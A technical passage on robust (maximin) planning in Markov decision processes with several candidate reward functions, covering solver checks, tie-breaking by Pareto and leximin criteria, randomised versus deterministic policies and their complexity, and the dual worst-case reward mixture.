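A correctly written program always has an optimal solution, because every policy gives a feasible $x$ and $t$ cannot exceed the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$. If the solver reports an unbounded program, the likely cause is a reversed inequality; if it reports an infeasible one, the likely causes are a sign restriction on $t$ or a mistake in the flow equations.

The next thing to check is the flow residual, which is the amount by which $x$ misses each flow equation:

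$$e(s) = \sum_a x(s,a) - p_0(s) - \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

Small residuals can have larger effects on the returns. Let $\pi$ be the policy that the ratio gives, and let $d$ be the difference between the computed $x$ and the true occupancy measure of $\pi$. Subtracting the equations for $\pi$ gives

$$d(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\Big[e(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s \mid s',a')\,d(s',a')\Big].$$

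Taking absolute values and summing, as in the proof that these equations have only one solution, gives $\sum|d| \le \sum|e| + \gamma\sum|d|$, so $\sum|d| \le \sum|e|/(1-\gamma)$. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, no return is off by more than this bound. With $\gamma = 0.99$, residuals whose absolute values sum to $10^{-6}$ can shift a return by up to $10^{-4}$. Using the fallback action instead of the ratio in some states can add a further small error.

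The entries of $x$ should add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Checking this can catch mistakes that don't show up in the residual, because the code computes the residual from the same transition table that the linear program uses. Suppose the table for the two-state example has 0.8 instead of 1 for the probability of staying in $s_0$ under action $a$. The solver then returns $x(s_0,a) \approx 1.07$ and $x(s_0,b) = x(s_1) \approx 0.36$. The residual is zero, but the total is 1.79 instead of 2. An error in a row that the policy never uses leaves the total unchanged, so the code should also confirm, before solving, that every row of the table adds up to 1.

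The most informative check evaluates the recovered policy from scratch, without using $x$. Let $v_k(s)$ be the expected discounted reward that the policy earns under candidate $k$ when it starts in state $s$. These values solve the linear system

$$v_k(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r_k(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v_k(s')\Big],$$

and the return is $V_k = \sum_s p_0(s)\,v_k(s)$. The flow equations count arrivals into each state, whereas these equations look ahead to the states that follow it, so a coding mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the other.

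For the two-state example with $\pi(a \mid s_0) = 0.75$, the equation under $r_1$ is $v_1(s_0) = 0.75 + 0.375\,v_1(s_0)$, which gives 1.2. Under $r_2$, the absorbing state has value $v_2(s_1) = 3 + \tfrac12 v_2(s_1) = 6$, so $v_2(s_0) = 0.375\,v_2(s_0) + 0.125 \times 6$, which also gives 1.2. Both values equal the program's $t$.

The lowest $V_k$ from this evaluation is what the policy guarantees in the model, even if the solver stopped early or made an error. To prove that no other policy guarantees more, the planner also needs an upper bound, which comes from the dual variables that most solvers return along with $x$.

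### Ties

The objective contains only $t$. Once the lowest return is as high as it can be, raising any of the other returns leaves the objective unchanged, so a policy can be optimal for the program and still waste reward. Consider an MDP with a single state, $\gamma = 0$ and three actions, so that a policy's return is simply its expected reward from one choice:

| Action | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ |
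|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| $c$ | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Every action has reward 1 under $r_1$, so no policy can guarantee more than 1. No action has a reward below 1 under any of the reward functions, so every policy guarantees at least 1. All policies are therefore maximin policies, including "always $a$", even though $b$ and $c$ both have higher rewards than $a$ under $r_2$ and $r_3$ and the same reward under $r_1$.

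One policy dominates another if its return is at least as high under every candidate and higher under at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. A policy is weakly Pareto optimal if no other policy has a higher return under every candidate at once. In the example, "always $a$" is weakly Pareto optimal, because no policy has a higher return under $r_1$, but it is not Pareto optimal.

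In Theorem 4.4 of his notes, Grand-Clément proves that every maximin policy is weakly Pareto optimal. This is because a policy with a higher return under every candidate would also have a higher worst case. He also proves that at least one maximin policy is Pareto optimal, though others may not be. So if all the optimal solutions have the same returns, they are all Pareto optimal. This applies to the two-state example, where the only optimal solution is $x = 1.2$.

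When there are ties, the policy depends on the solver. The simplex method moves between corners of the feasible set and returns one of them, which in the example might be "always $a$". Interior-point methods approach the optimum from inside the feasible set. Unless a final step moves the answer to a corner, they tend to return a blend of the tied solutions, which in the example would take $a$ some of the time. Changing the solver, or even the order of the columns, can therefore change the policy without changing $t$.

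The problem also arises outside MDPs. *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* argues that worst-case solutions of linear optimisation problems need not be Pareto optimal and can be inefficient in practice, and it proposes ways to test for this. For MDPs, the test is one more linear program, which maximises the sum of the returns while keeping each return at least as high as its value $V_k$ under the current policy. If the sum increases, the new policy dominates the old one. Starting from "always $a$", whose returns sum to 3, the test finds "always $b$", whose returns sum to 11.

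Because of rounding, the code has to ignore very small increases in the sum. But it should not build this tolerance into the definition of dominance the way *Policy Aggregation* (2024) does. Under that paper's definition, a policy is Pareto optimal up to $\epsilon$ unless another policy raises every return by at least $\epsilon$ and at least one return by more. This suits the voting-style problems the paper studies, but it would count "always $a$" as Pareto optimal up to $\epsilon$ for any positive $\epsilon$, because no policy can raise the return under $r_1$.

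### Breaking the ties

The simplest repair comes from Grand-Clément's proof that a Pareto optimal maximin policy exists. Solve the maximin program and call its value $t^*$. Then solve a second program:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_k \sum_{s,a} r_k(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} r_k(s,a)\,x(s,a) \ge t^* \ \text{ for every } k,$$

together with the flow constraints and $x \ge 0$. If another policy dominated the result, it would satisfy the same constraints and have a larger sum, which is impossible. In practice, $t^*$ should be lowered slightly, for example by $10^{-7}$, because rounding may have left it just above what any policy can achieve. The guarantee falls by the same amount.

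A single program that maximises $t + \epsilon\sum_k V_k$ can replace the two programs if $\epsilon$ is small enough, but the threshold depends on the problem. In the two-state example, the sum of the returns is $3 - 0.5x$. Up to $x = 1.2$, the combined objective is $x + \epsilon(3 - 0.5x)$, which rises with $x$ only if $\epsilon$ is below 2. With a larger $\epsilon$, the optimal policy is "always $b$" and the guarantee drops to 0. If $\epsilon$ is tiny, the solver may treat differences in the sum as rounding error. Solving two programs avoids having to choose $\epsilon$.

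Maximising the sum settles the ties as an average would. In the small example it picks "always $b$", with returns $(1,2,8)$, because 8 under $r_3$ more than makes up for 2 under $r_2$. A cautious planner can instead apply maximin again to the remaining returns. Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, define the order this requires, which they call leximin and others call lexicographic maximin. To compare two policies, we sort each one's returns from lowest to highest and find the first place where the two lists differ. The policy with the higher return there is better. Under leximin, $(1,4,4)$ beats $(1,2,8)$, although its sum is smaller.

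One way to compute a leximin policy is to freeze only the returns that no maximin policy can raise above $t^*$ and maximise the lowest of the others. A single solution is not enough to identify these returns, because a return that equals $t^*$ in one solution may be higher under another maximin policy. For example, if the solver outputs "always $a$", all three returns equal 1, and freezing them all ends the search at a dominated policy.

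The algorithm that Hartman and colleagues adapt from Ogryczak and Śliwiński (2006) never has to identify them. At stage $m$ it maximises the sum of the $m$ smallest returns, while keeping the sums from all earlier stages at least as high as they were. The first stage is the ordinary maximin program, and after stage $K$ the policy is leximin optimal. Each stage is still a linear program, because the sum of the $m$ smallest returns equals the largest value of

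$$m\,u - \sum_k d_k \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad d_k \ge u - V_k, \quad d_k \ge 0.$$

To see why, suppose $u$ is the $m$-th smallest return. Then each $d_k$ is the amount by which $V_k$ falls below $u$, or zero if it doesn't. Subtracting these shortfalls from $m\,u$ gives the sum of the $m$ smallest returns, and no other $u$ gives a larger value. The variables $u$ and $d_1,\dots,d_K$ play the same role as $t$, and each sum carried over from an earlier stage needs its own set of these variables.

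In the small example, the first stage gives 1. At the second stage, the two smallest returns consist of the fixed 1 and the lower of $V_2$ and $V_3$. If the agent takes $b$ with probability $q$ and $c$ otherwise, then $V_2 = 5 - 3q$ and $V_3 = 2 + 6q$. These are equal at $q = 1/3$, where both are 4, so the sum is 5. The third stage can improve nothing further, and the policies compare as follows:

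| Method | Policy | Returns | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin program alone | Any, possibly always $a$ | As low as $(1,1,1)$ | 3 or more |
| Then maximise the sum | Always $b$ | $(1,2,8)$ | 11 |
| Lexicographic maximin | $b$ with probability 1/3, $c$ with 2/3 | $(1,4,4)$ | 9 |

Maximising the sum of the returns takes one extra linear program, and lexicographic maximin takes $K-1$. Once the maximin value is guaranteed, maximising the sum makes sense if the planner considers the candidate rewards roughly equally plausible. Lexicographic maximin suits a planner who has no basis for judging their relative plausibility, or who treats the returns as the interests of different people.

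### Ties in a driving simulator

Syed and colleagues encountered the problem in an experiment with a simulated car on a busy three-lane highway. The agent could move left or right and drive faster or slower. There were three candidate reward functions. At each step, the collision reward was 0 if the car touched another car and 1/2 otherwise, the road reward was 0 if the car was on the grass and 1/2 otherwise, and the speed reward was 1/2, 3/4 or 1, depending on its speed. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest possible returns were 5, 5 and 10, respectively.

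The agent learned from one of three artificial experts, each optimal for one candidate reward and mediocre for the others. The "fast" expert drove fast but had 1.1 collisions per second and left the road 10 times per second. The "avoid" expert drove slowly and never collided, but left the road just as often. The "road" expert drove slowly and stayed on the road, but had 1.1 collisions per second.

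The linear program looked for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the expert. For comparison, the researchers ran their earlier multiplicative-weights method, which repeatedly solves an ordinary MDP under a weighted average of the candidates and moves weight towards those on which the agent is doing badly. Both methods have the same theoretical guarantee. The researchers then scored each policy under 10,000 randomly drawn weightings of the three reward functions:

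| Expert | Expert's score | Linear program | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoid | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

The linear program's policies beat the experts but scored 10 to 17 per cent below those of the other method. When the expert was optimal for the true reward, both methods matched the expert exactly. Syed and colleagues tentatively suggest that when several policies are better than the expert's, the linear program does not select well among them.

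The design of the experiment supports this explanation, because each expert already earns the highest possible return under one candidate. No policy can improve on the expert there, so the largest guaranteed improvement is zero. The expert's own policy attains this optimum, as does any policy that matches it under that candidate and is no worse under the other two. The linear program therefore scores a careful fast driver no higher than a reckless one. The multiplicative-weights method keeps a positive weight on every candidate, so it uses all three to compute each policy.

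The scoring also favours policies that break ties well. Returns are linear in the weights, so if the random draws are symmetric across the three candidates, the average score is proportional to the sum of the three returns. (The drawn weights cannot have summed to 1, because then no policy could average more than $20/3$, or about 6.7. This affects the scale of the scores but not their order.) The second program maximises that sum at a fixed $t^*$, so its policy would score at least as high as any other with the same guarantee. Syed and colleagues did not run it. They tested only one simulator, with experts whose design made ties certain, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other problems.

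## Why the policy randomises, and the cost of forbidding it

The maximin policy in the two-state example takes $a$ with probability 0.75, although any single reward function has a deterministic optimal policy. To see why the maximin policy randomises, we can plot each policy as a point with $V_1$ on the horizontal axis and $V_2$ on the vertical axis. Every policy has the same returns as some mixture of deterministic policies, so the achievable points in the example form the line segment from $(2,0)$ to $(0,3)$.

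Maximising a weighted average of the two returns means moving a straight line outwards until it is about to leave the segment. The line's last contact always includes at least one end of the segment, and both ends are deterministic policies. For the minimum, the points where both returns are at least $v$ form the quadrant $V_1 \ge v$, $V_2 \ge v$, whose corner lies on the diagonal. As $v$ rises, the corner moves up the diagonal, and the quadrant last touches the segment at $(1.2, 1.2)$, well away from both ends.

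Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives*, give a starker example. The agent chooses once between two absorbing states, each of which gives a reward of 1 per step under a different reward function. Every deterministic policy gets no reward under one of the two functions, whereas a policy that tosses a fair coin has an expected reward of half the maximum under both. Memory doesn't help, because the agent has nothing to remember when it makes its only choice.

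### When a deterministic policy is enough

We now add a third action $c$ to the two-state example. It keeps the agent in $s_0$ and gives a reward of $p$ per step under both reward functions, so "always $c$" has returns $(2p, 2p)$. At $p = 0.6$ the returns are $(1.2, 1.2)$, and this deterministic policy ties with the randomised one. If $p$ is larger, "always $c$" is the only maximin policy. If $p$ is smaller, its point falls below the segment, and no maximin policy takes $c$.

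We can check this by weighting the returns as $0.6V_1 + 0.4V_2$. "Always $a$" and "always $b$" both score 1.2, and "always $c$" scores $2p$. A policy's worst case can't exceed its weighted average, so no policy can guarantee more than the larger of 1.2 and $2p$.

Horčík, Torralba and colleagues describe a similar tie in *Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games*. A traveller can take one of three roads, which cost 1, 5 and 53. A robber waits on one of the first two and takes 100 if the traveller comes by. Choosing between the first two roads with a fair coin has an expected cost of 53 wherever the robber is, the same as the third road. If the third road cost 52, the traveller should always take it, but if it cost 54, the coin toss would be better.

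Randomisation is also unnecessary if one candidate gives the lowest reward for every state-action pair. Visit counts are never negative, so that candidate gives the lowest return under every policy, and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP. This happens whenever the rewards of different state-action pairs can vary independently, because all the lowest values can then occur together. Most lists of candidates have no such member. They usually include trade-offs, where one candidate gives a higher reward than another for some behaviour and a lower reward for other behaviour.

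### How many states need a random choice

A maximin policy may need to randomise, but with $K$ candidate rewards, some maximin policy does so in at most $K-1$ states, however large the MDP is.

The proof counts the positive entries of a corner solution. These are corners of the maximin program, which includes $t$ and the $K$ inequalities, so they need not be corners of the flow polytope. Write each inequality as an equation,

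$$\sum_{s,a} r_k(s,a)\,x(s,a) - t - u_k = 0, \qquad u_k \ge 0,$$

where $u_k$ is the margin by which the return under candidate $k$ exceeds $t$. The test for corners of the flow polytope carries over with one change: because $t$ can have any sign, its column always counts. At a corner, then, the columns of $t$, of the positive $x(s,a)$ and of the positive $u_k$ are linearly independent.

Suppose the agent visits $m$ states. The columns in question have non-zero entries only in the $m$ flow equations for those states and in the $K$ equations for the returns. There can be at most $m + K$ independent columns, and $t$ accounts for one of them, so

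$$\#\{x(s,a) > 0\} + \#\{u_k > 0\} \le m + K - 1.$$

Each visited state has at least one positive $x(s,a)$, which leaves at most $K-1$ other positive $x(s,a)$ across all states. A state randomises only if it has at least one of these extra actions, so at most $K-1$ states randomise. The bound is tighter if some returns lie strictly above $t$, because each of those has a positive slack variable that counts towards the limit on positive variables. If $L$ candidates tie for the lowest return, at most $L-1$ states randomise.

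In the two-state example, $m = 2$ and $K = 2$, so at most three entries can be positive, and in the solution exactly three are: $x(s_0,a)$, $x(s_0,b)$ and the visits to $s_1$. With 1,000 states and 20 candidates, the policy needs to randomise in at most 19 states. The $K-1$ positive entries beyond one per state can also all belong to the same state. For example, if an MDP has a single state and $K$ actions, and each action has reward 1 under its own candidate and 0 under the others, the maximin policy takes all $K$ actions with equal probability.

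The same count shows that mixing at most $K$ deterministic policies is enough. The planner draws policy $\pi_j$ with probability $\lambda_j$ and maximises $t$ subject to $t \le \sum_j \lambda_j V_k(\pi_j)$ for every $k$. This program has $K$ inequalities and one equation, $\sum_j \lambda_j = 1$, so a basic optimal solution has $K+1$ basic variables. One of them is $t$, so at most $K$ of the $\lambda_j$ are positive.

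Converting such a mixture into a stationary policy can produce one that randomises in many states. Two deterministic policies may choose different actions in hundreds of states, and the converted policy randomises in each of those that both policies visit. By contrast, with two candidate reward functions, a policy at a corner of the original program's feasible region randomises in at most one state.

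### Removing unnecessary randomisation

Interior-point solvers tend to blend tied solutions, so they can return a policy that randomises far more than this. If the two-state example had ten identical copies of action $a$, the solver might spread the 1.2 visits over all ten. Users can fix this by solving the program again with the simplex method or by switching on crossover, the solver's final step to a corner, which they sometimes turn off to save time.

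The planner can also move to a corner by hand. Suppose $x$ is optimal and has more than $m + K - 1$ positive entries. Look for a change $d$, non-zero only where $x$ is positive, and a number $\delta$ such that

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,d(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s, \qquad \sum_{s,a} r_k(s,a)\,d(s,a) = \delta \quad \text{for every } k.$$

There are more unknowns than equations, so a non-zero solution exists. Adding a small multiple of $d$ to $x$ keeps the flow constraints satisfied and changes all $K$ returns by the same amount. Because $x$ is optimal, $\delta$ must be 0; otherwise a small step along $d$ or $-d$ would raise the guarantee. The planner can therefore move $x$ along $d$ without changing any return until some entry of $x$ reaches zero, and repeat this until at most $m + K - 1$ positive entries remain.

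The procedure leaves every return unchanged, so it can be used after breaking ties by maximising the sum or by lexicographic maximin without losing any gains from those steps.

The direction of the move can affect how much the final policy randomises. Take a single state with $\gamma = 0$ and three actions with rewards $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1.5,1.5)$. A solver might return the probabilities $(0.25, 0.25, 0.5)$, and the change $d = (1, 1, -2)$ leaves both returns at 1.5. Moving along $d$ leads to $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which randomises equally between the first two actions, while moving along $-d$ leads to $(0,0,1)$, which is deterministic. Both are corners, so a corner solution limits the randomisation but doesn't always minimise it.

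### What the draw protects

The maximin value is an expectation that the planner calculates before any random choice. In the two-state example, drawing "always $a$" with probability 0.6 and "always $b$" otherwise has an expected return of 1.2, but each policy earns nothing under one candidate reward function. If $r_1$ is right, the agent gets 0 on 40% of runs. The traveller can hedge either by taking the third road, which costs 53 every time, or by tossing a coin, which costs 1 or 5 when it goes well and 101 or 105 when it does not.

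Horčík and colleagues point out that the planner can announce the policy's probabilities publicly without giving the opponent an advantage, because the planner chose them to do as well as possible against the opponent's best response. They apply this to a wildlife park, where a poacher lays a snare and a ranger can check only some of the locations each day. In one of their scenarios, the ranger's best policy draws one of four patrol loops, with probabilities ranging from about 17% to 42%. A poacher who knows these probabilities still doesn't know where the ranger will go today.

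The protection disappears if the poacher watches the ranger set out and then lays the snare. When the adversary sees the draw before choosing the reward function, the planner's expected return falls from the first of these expressions to the second:

$$\min_k \sum_j \lambda_j V_k(\pi_j) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j \lambda_j \min_k V_k(\pi_j).$$

The second expression averages the worst cases of the individual policies, so it can't exceed the best of those worst cases. By this measure, drawing a policy at random is no better than picking the best deterministic one. In the two-state example, the first expression is 1.2 and the second is 0.

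The average return over many independent draws is likely to be close to the expected return. If 1,000 robots each make their own draw in the two-state example, their average return is within 0.1 of 1.2 at least 95% of the time, whichever candidate is right. This averaging does not occur if all the robots follow one shared draw. The planner can get an average of exactly 1.2 under both candidates, without randomising, by assigning "always $a$" to 600 robots and "always $b$" to the other 400.

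### Does randomising hedge against ambiguity?

When the adversary only represents the planner's ignorance, no real opponent observes the random draw. Decision theorists still disagree about whether randomising helps in this case. They call uncertainty "ambiguity" when the probabilities are unknown. In the standard example, one urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and many people would rather bet on a colour from another urn they know to be half red.

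Howard Raiffa objected to this preference in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Someone who faces the unknown urn can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. The chance of winning is then one half, whatever the urn contains, so the unknown urn is no worse than the known one. The randomised policy's value of 1.2 in the maximin program comes from the same calculation.

The opposing view judges the bet after the coin has landed. The person holds a bet on red, say, and knows as little about the urn as before. Anyone who disliked that bet before the toss has the same reason to dislike it now, because the toss only decided which of two unattractive bets to hold. In the two-state example, a planner who draws "always $b$" and then applies the maximin criterion again finds a guarantee of 0 and would prefer to draw again. The planner benefits from randomising only by committing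 to the result.

Kota Saito's *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (2015) treats the question as one about beliefs. It models people who differ in how far they believe that randomising removes the effect of the uncertainty, and measures this belief with a parameter between 0 and 1. In the two-state example, a person values the draw at 1.2 times their parameter.

In Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang's *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (2020), the value of randomising depends on timing. Nature settles part of the uncertainty before the person moves and the rest afterwards, and randomising hedges only against the part that is already settled. Suppose that nature has already decided whether the probability of $r_1$ is above or below one half, and will fix the exact probability after seeing the draw. If it is above one half, "always $a$" is worth at least 1 and "always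 $b$" at least 0. If it is below, they are worth at least 0 and 1.5. The 60–40 draw then guarantees 0.6 in both cases, halfway between the 0 it would guarantee if nature settled everything after the draw and the 1.2 it would guarantee if nature settled everything before.

Raiffa's position seems stronger for candidate reward functions, because the right one usually depends on what people want, and a random draw can't change that. But this supports only the claim about expected return. A planner who has only one run and needs to avoid a disastrous outcome may reasonably care more about the worst case after the draw, and should then compare deterministic policies.

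### Practical objections

Some applications rule out random actions for other reasons. In Grand-Clément's healthcare example, the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments. A randomised policy would draw a treatment at random each time a patient had a given condition, and a clinician would have to explain why part of the decision was left to chance. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) notes that randomisation also makes behaviour harder to reproduce, which complicates debugging, and that it is unsuitable for product design, where every unit should have the same design. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that some circuits have no source of randomness.

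The objection about debugging is the easiest to address, because the agent can use a pseudorandom generator and record its seed. If the agent also draws a whole policy at the start of each run, engineers have at most $K$ deterministic policies to inspect and one draw per run to record. Neither measure makes it easier to justify a random treatment to a patient.

### What a deterministic policy can guarantee

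If the planner forbids randomisation, the guarantee depends on whether the policy may use memory. In the two-state example, a deterministic policy with a clock can stay in $s_0$ for $n$ steps and then move. Its returns are

$$V_1 = 2 - 2\cdot 2^{-n}, \qquad V_2 = 3\cdot 2^{-n}.$$

Staying for one step gives $(1, 1.5)$, and staying for two gives $(1.5, 0.75)$. The best worst case is therefore 1.

| Policies allowed | Best policy | $V_1$ | $V_2$ | Worst case |
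|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary deterministic | Always $a$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deterministic with a clock | $a$ once, then $b$ | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Randomised | $a$ with probability 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

"Always $b$" also has a worst case of 0. Forbidding randomisation removes a sixth of the guarantee if the agent has a clock, and all of it otherwise.

A deterministic agent that counts steps comes closer to the randomised policy's guarantee when $\gamma$ is closer to 1, because each step is then a smaller share of the discounted total. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the randomised policy guarantees 74.81, and a deterministic agent that stays for 137 steps and then moves guarantees 74.76.

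However, replacing randomisation with memory can require many memory states. Delgrange and colleagues describe an MDP in which a stationary policy gets the required returns by taking one action with probability $0.5^k$. A deterministic policy needs $k$ memory states to get the same returns.

### Finding the best deterministic policy

To find the best stationary deterministic policy, add a variable $z(s,a)$ for each state-action pair to the maximin program. It equals 1 if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise:

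$$z(s,a) \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_a z(s,a) = 1 \ \text{ for every } s, \qquad x(s,a) \le \frac{z(s,a)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last constraint allows visits only to the chosen actions, and it doesn't restrict those visits because no entry of $x$ can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Delgrange and colleagues use the same construction for undiscounted rewards, with a separate upper limit for each state in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Tighter limits generally help the solver.

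Allowing $z$ to take fractional values recovers the ordinary maximin program, since $z(s,a)$ can then be the probability of taking $a$ in $s$. Mixed-integer solvers normally start from this relaxation, so their first upper bound is the randomised maximin value.

The planner can allow limited memory by making one copy of every state for each memory state and letting each action also choose the next memory state. A stationary deterministic policy on the enlarged MDP is then a deterministic policy with memory on the original one. Two memory states are enough for the policy that takes $a$ once and then $b$.

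These programs can be much harder to solve than the original. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deciding whether some policy reaches a given list of returns can be done in polynomial time if policies may randomise, but is NP-complete if they must be stationary and deterministic. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and finding one would give fast algorithms for a large class of other hard problems.

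The hardness proof uses a line of states, each with a number attached, that the agent passes through once. In each state, the agent chooses which of two reward functions gives that number as its reward, and the other gives zero. Later rewards are scaled up to cancel the discounting, so the two returns always add up to the total of the numbers. A deterministic policy can therefore guarantee half the total only by splitting the numbers into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete, so finding the deterministic maximin policy is NP-hard even with two reward functions.

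With the numbers 3, 5 and 6, the total is 14, and a randomised policy can guarantee 7. It gives the 6 to $r_1$ and the 5 to $r_2$, and gives the 3 to $r_1$ with probability 1/3 and to $r_2$ otherwise. This takes only one random choice, consistent with the $K-1$ bound. No group of these numbers adds up to 7, so a deterministic policy can guarantee at most 6. Memory makes no difference, because the agent never returns to a state and always reaches each one with the same history. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that the problem is still NP-hard for deterministic policies with memory, but leave its exact complexity open.

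Problems that are hard in this sense can still be solvable at useful sizes. Delgrange and colleagues used their programs to approximate the full set of Pareto optimal returns on 13 benchmarks, with the Storm model checker, the Gurobi solver and a two-hour limit. The benchmarks often had more than $10^{10\,000}$ stationary deterministic policies. This approximation requires solving many mixed-integer programs, whereas finding a maximin policy requires solving one.

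Running time depended on more than the number of states. A drone-planning model with about 200,000 states and two objectives took 400 seconds at the coarser precision. A scheduling model with only 117 states and three objectives took 2,042 seconds, and a three-objective model with 1,795 states timed out. In a team-formation model with 1,847 states, adding a third objective raised the time from 2 seconds to 165. Planning with many candidate rewards is therefore likely to take longer than it did in these two- and three-objective tests.

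Rounding the randomised policy is worth trying before starting a long mixed-integer computation. A corner solution uses at most $K-1$ actions beyond one per state, so choosing one action in each randomised state gives at most $2^{K-1}$ deterministic policies. For small $K$, the planner can evaluate them all and compare the best with the randomised maximin value, which no deterministic policy can exceed. If the gap is small enough, the planner can skip the mixed-integer program.

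However, rounding can miss the best deterministic policy. In the example with 3, 5 and 6, rounding the random choice for the 3 gives a guarantee of 6, the best possible for a deterministic policy. Another corner solution gives the 3 to $r_1$, the 5 to $r_2$, and the 6 to $r_1$ with probability 2/3. It also guarantees 7, but rounding it guarantees at most 5.

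## Reading the worst-case mixture from the dual solution

The dual linear program gives the upper bound needed to prove a policy optimal. Its solution includes a set of weights on the candidate rewards, called the worst-case mixture. These weights show which candidates limit the guarantee, but they do not determine the maximin policy.

### The dual program

Give each candidate a weight $w_k \ge 0$, with the weights adding up to 1, and write $r_w = \sum_k w_k r_k$ for the mixture reward. In the maximin program, $t$ cannot exceed any of the returns, so it cannot exceed their weighted average either:

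$$t \le \sum_k w_k \sum_{s,a} r_k(s,a)\,x(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} r_w(s,a)\,x(s,a).$$

Now choose a number $v(s)$ for each state, multiply the flow equation for $s$ by $v(s)$, and add up the results. Collecting the terms in each $x(s,a)$ gives

$$\sum_s p_0(s)\,v(s) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\Big[v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

If every bracket is at least $r_w(s,a)$, the right side is at least $\sum r_w(s,a)\,x(s,a)$, because no entry of $x$ is negative. The left side is then an upper bound on $t$ for every policy. The dual program looks for the lowest bound of this kind:

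$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_s p_0(s)\,v(s) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & v(s) \ge \sum_k w_k r_k(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') && \text{for every } s, a, \\
& \sum_k w_k = 1, \qquad w_k \ge 0 && \text{for } k = 1,\dots,K.
\end{aligned}
$$

The two programs have the same optimal value by the duality theorem of linear programming. Park and colleagues derive the same dual by writing the maximin program in matrix form. They point out that the weights affect the objective only through the constraints on $v$.

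For fixed weights, this is the standard linear program for an MDP with the reward function $r_w$. Its value, $L(w)$, is the highest return that any policy can earn under $r_w$. The dual therefore describes an adversary who chooses the mixture that minimizes $L(w)$.

In the two-state example, the constraints for actions $a$ and $b$ in $s_0$ and for the absorbing state are

$$v(s_0) \ge w_1 + \tfrac12 v(s_0), \qquad v(s_0) \ge \tfrac12 v(s_1), \qquad v(s_1) \ge 3w_2 + \tfrac12 v(s_1).$$

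They simplify to $v(s_0) \ge 2w_1$ and $v(s_1) \ge 6w_2$, and hence $v(s_0) \ge 3w_2$. The agent starts in $s_0$, so $L(w)$ is the larger of $2w_1$ and $3w_2$. It is lowest where the two are equal, at $w^* = (0.6, 0.4)$, with $v(s_0) = 1.2$ and $v(s_1) = 2.4$. The bound of 1.2 matches the maximin value from the first program.

On a graph with $w_1$ on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the weighted return $w_1V_1 + (1-w_1)V_2$ on the vertical axis, each policy is a straight line with height $V_2$ at the left end and $V_1$ at the right end. The line for "always $a$" rises from 0 to 2, the line for "always $b$" falls from 3 to 0, and the line for the maximin policy is flat at 1.2. The function $L$ is the upper edge of all these lines, a V with its lowest point at $w_1 = 0.6$. No policy's line can pass above the bottom of the V, so every line has at least one end at or below 1.2. A policy's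 worst case is the lower end of its line, so no policy has a worst case above 1.2.

In larger problems, $L$ has the same shape with more linear pieces. Park and colleagues prove that $L$ is always convex and piecewise linear. It is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, one for each stationary deterministic policy.

### The minimax equality

Since the two programs have the same value,

$$\max_\pi \min_w \sum_k w_k V_k(\pi) = \min_w \max_\pi \sum_k w_k V_k(\pi).$$

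The left side, where the planner commits first, is the maximin value, because an adversary who already knows the policy gains nothing from mixing candidate reward functions. The value is the same when the adversary commits first, as on the right side.

Grand-Clément proves the equality for any convex and compact set of reward functions. Syed and Schapire derive it from von Neumann's minimax theorem, treating the problem as a matrix game with one column for each deterministic policy. They use it to show that an apprentice can always do at least as well as the expert it watches. If the adversary fixes the weights first, some deterministic policy is optimal for the resulting reward function, so it is at least as good as the expert's. The apprentice's guaranteed improvement is therefore at least zero when the adversary moves first and, by the equality, also when the apprentice moves first.

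Both sides must be free to mix. If the adversary had to commit to a single candidate in the two-state example, the planner would earn 2 or 3, depending on the candidate, so the adversary could not hold the planner below 2. If the planner had to commit first to a stationary deterministic policy, it could guarantee only 0.

The theorem also places conditions on the payoff, which are met here because the payoff is linear in the weights and in the occupancy measure. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) gives a related payoff for which the equality fails. This payoff is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best policy for the adversary's chosen mixture. If the adversary moves first, the planner plays that best policy and the shortfall is zero. If the planner moves first and two of the possible environments have no optimal policy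 in common, the adversary can always force a positive shortfall.

### Which candidates can carry weight

An optimal $x^*$ and optimal weights $w^*$ form a saddle point. Writing $V_k(x)$ for the return $\sum r_k(s,a)\,x(s,a)$, this means that for every feasible $x$ and all weights $w$,

$$\sum_k w^*_k V_k(x) \;\le\; \sum_k w^*_k V_k(x^*) \;\le\; \sum_k w_k V_k(x^*).$$

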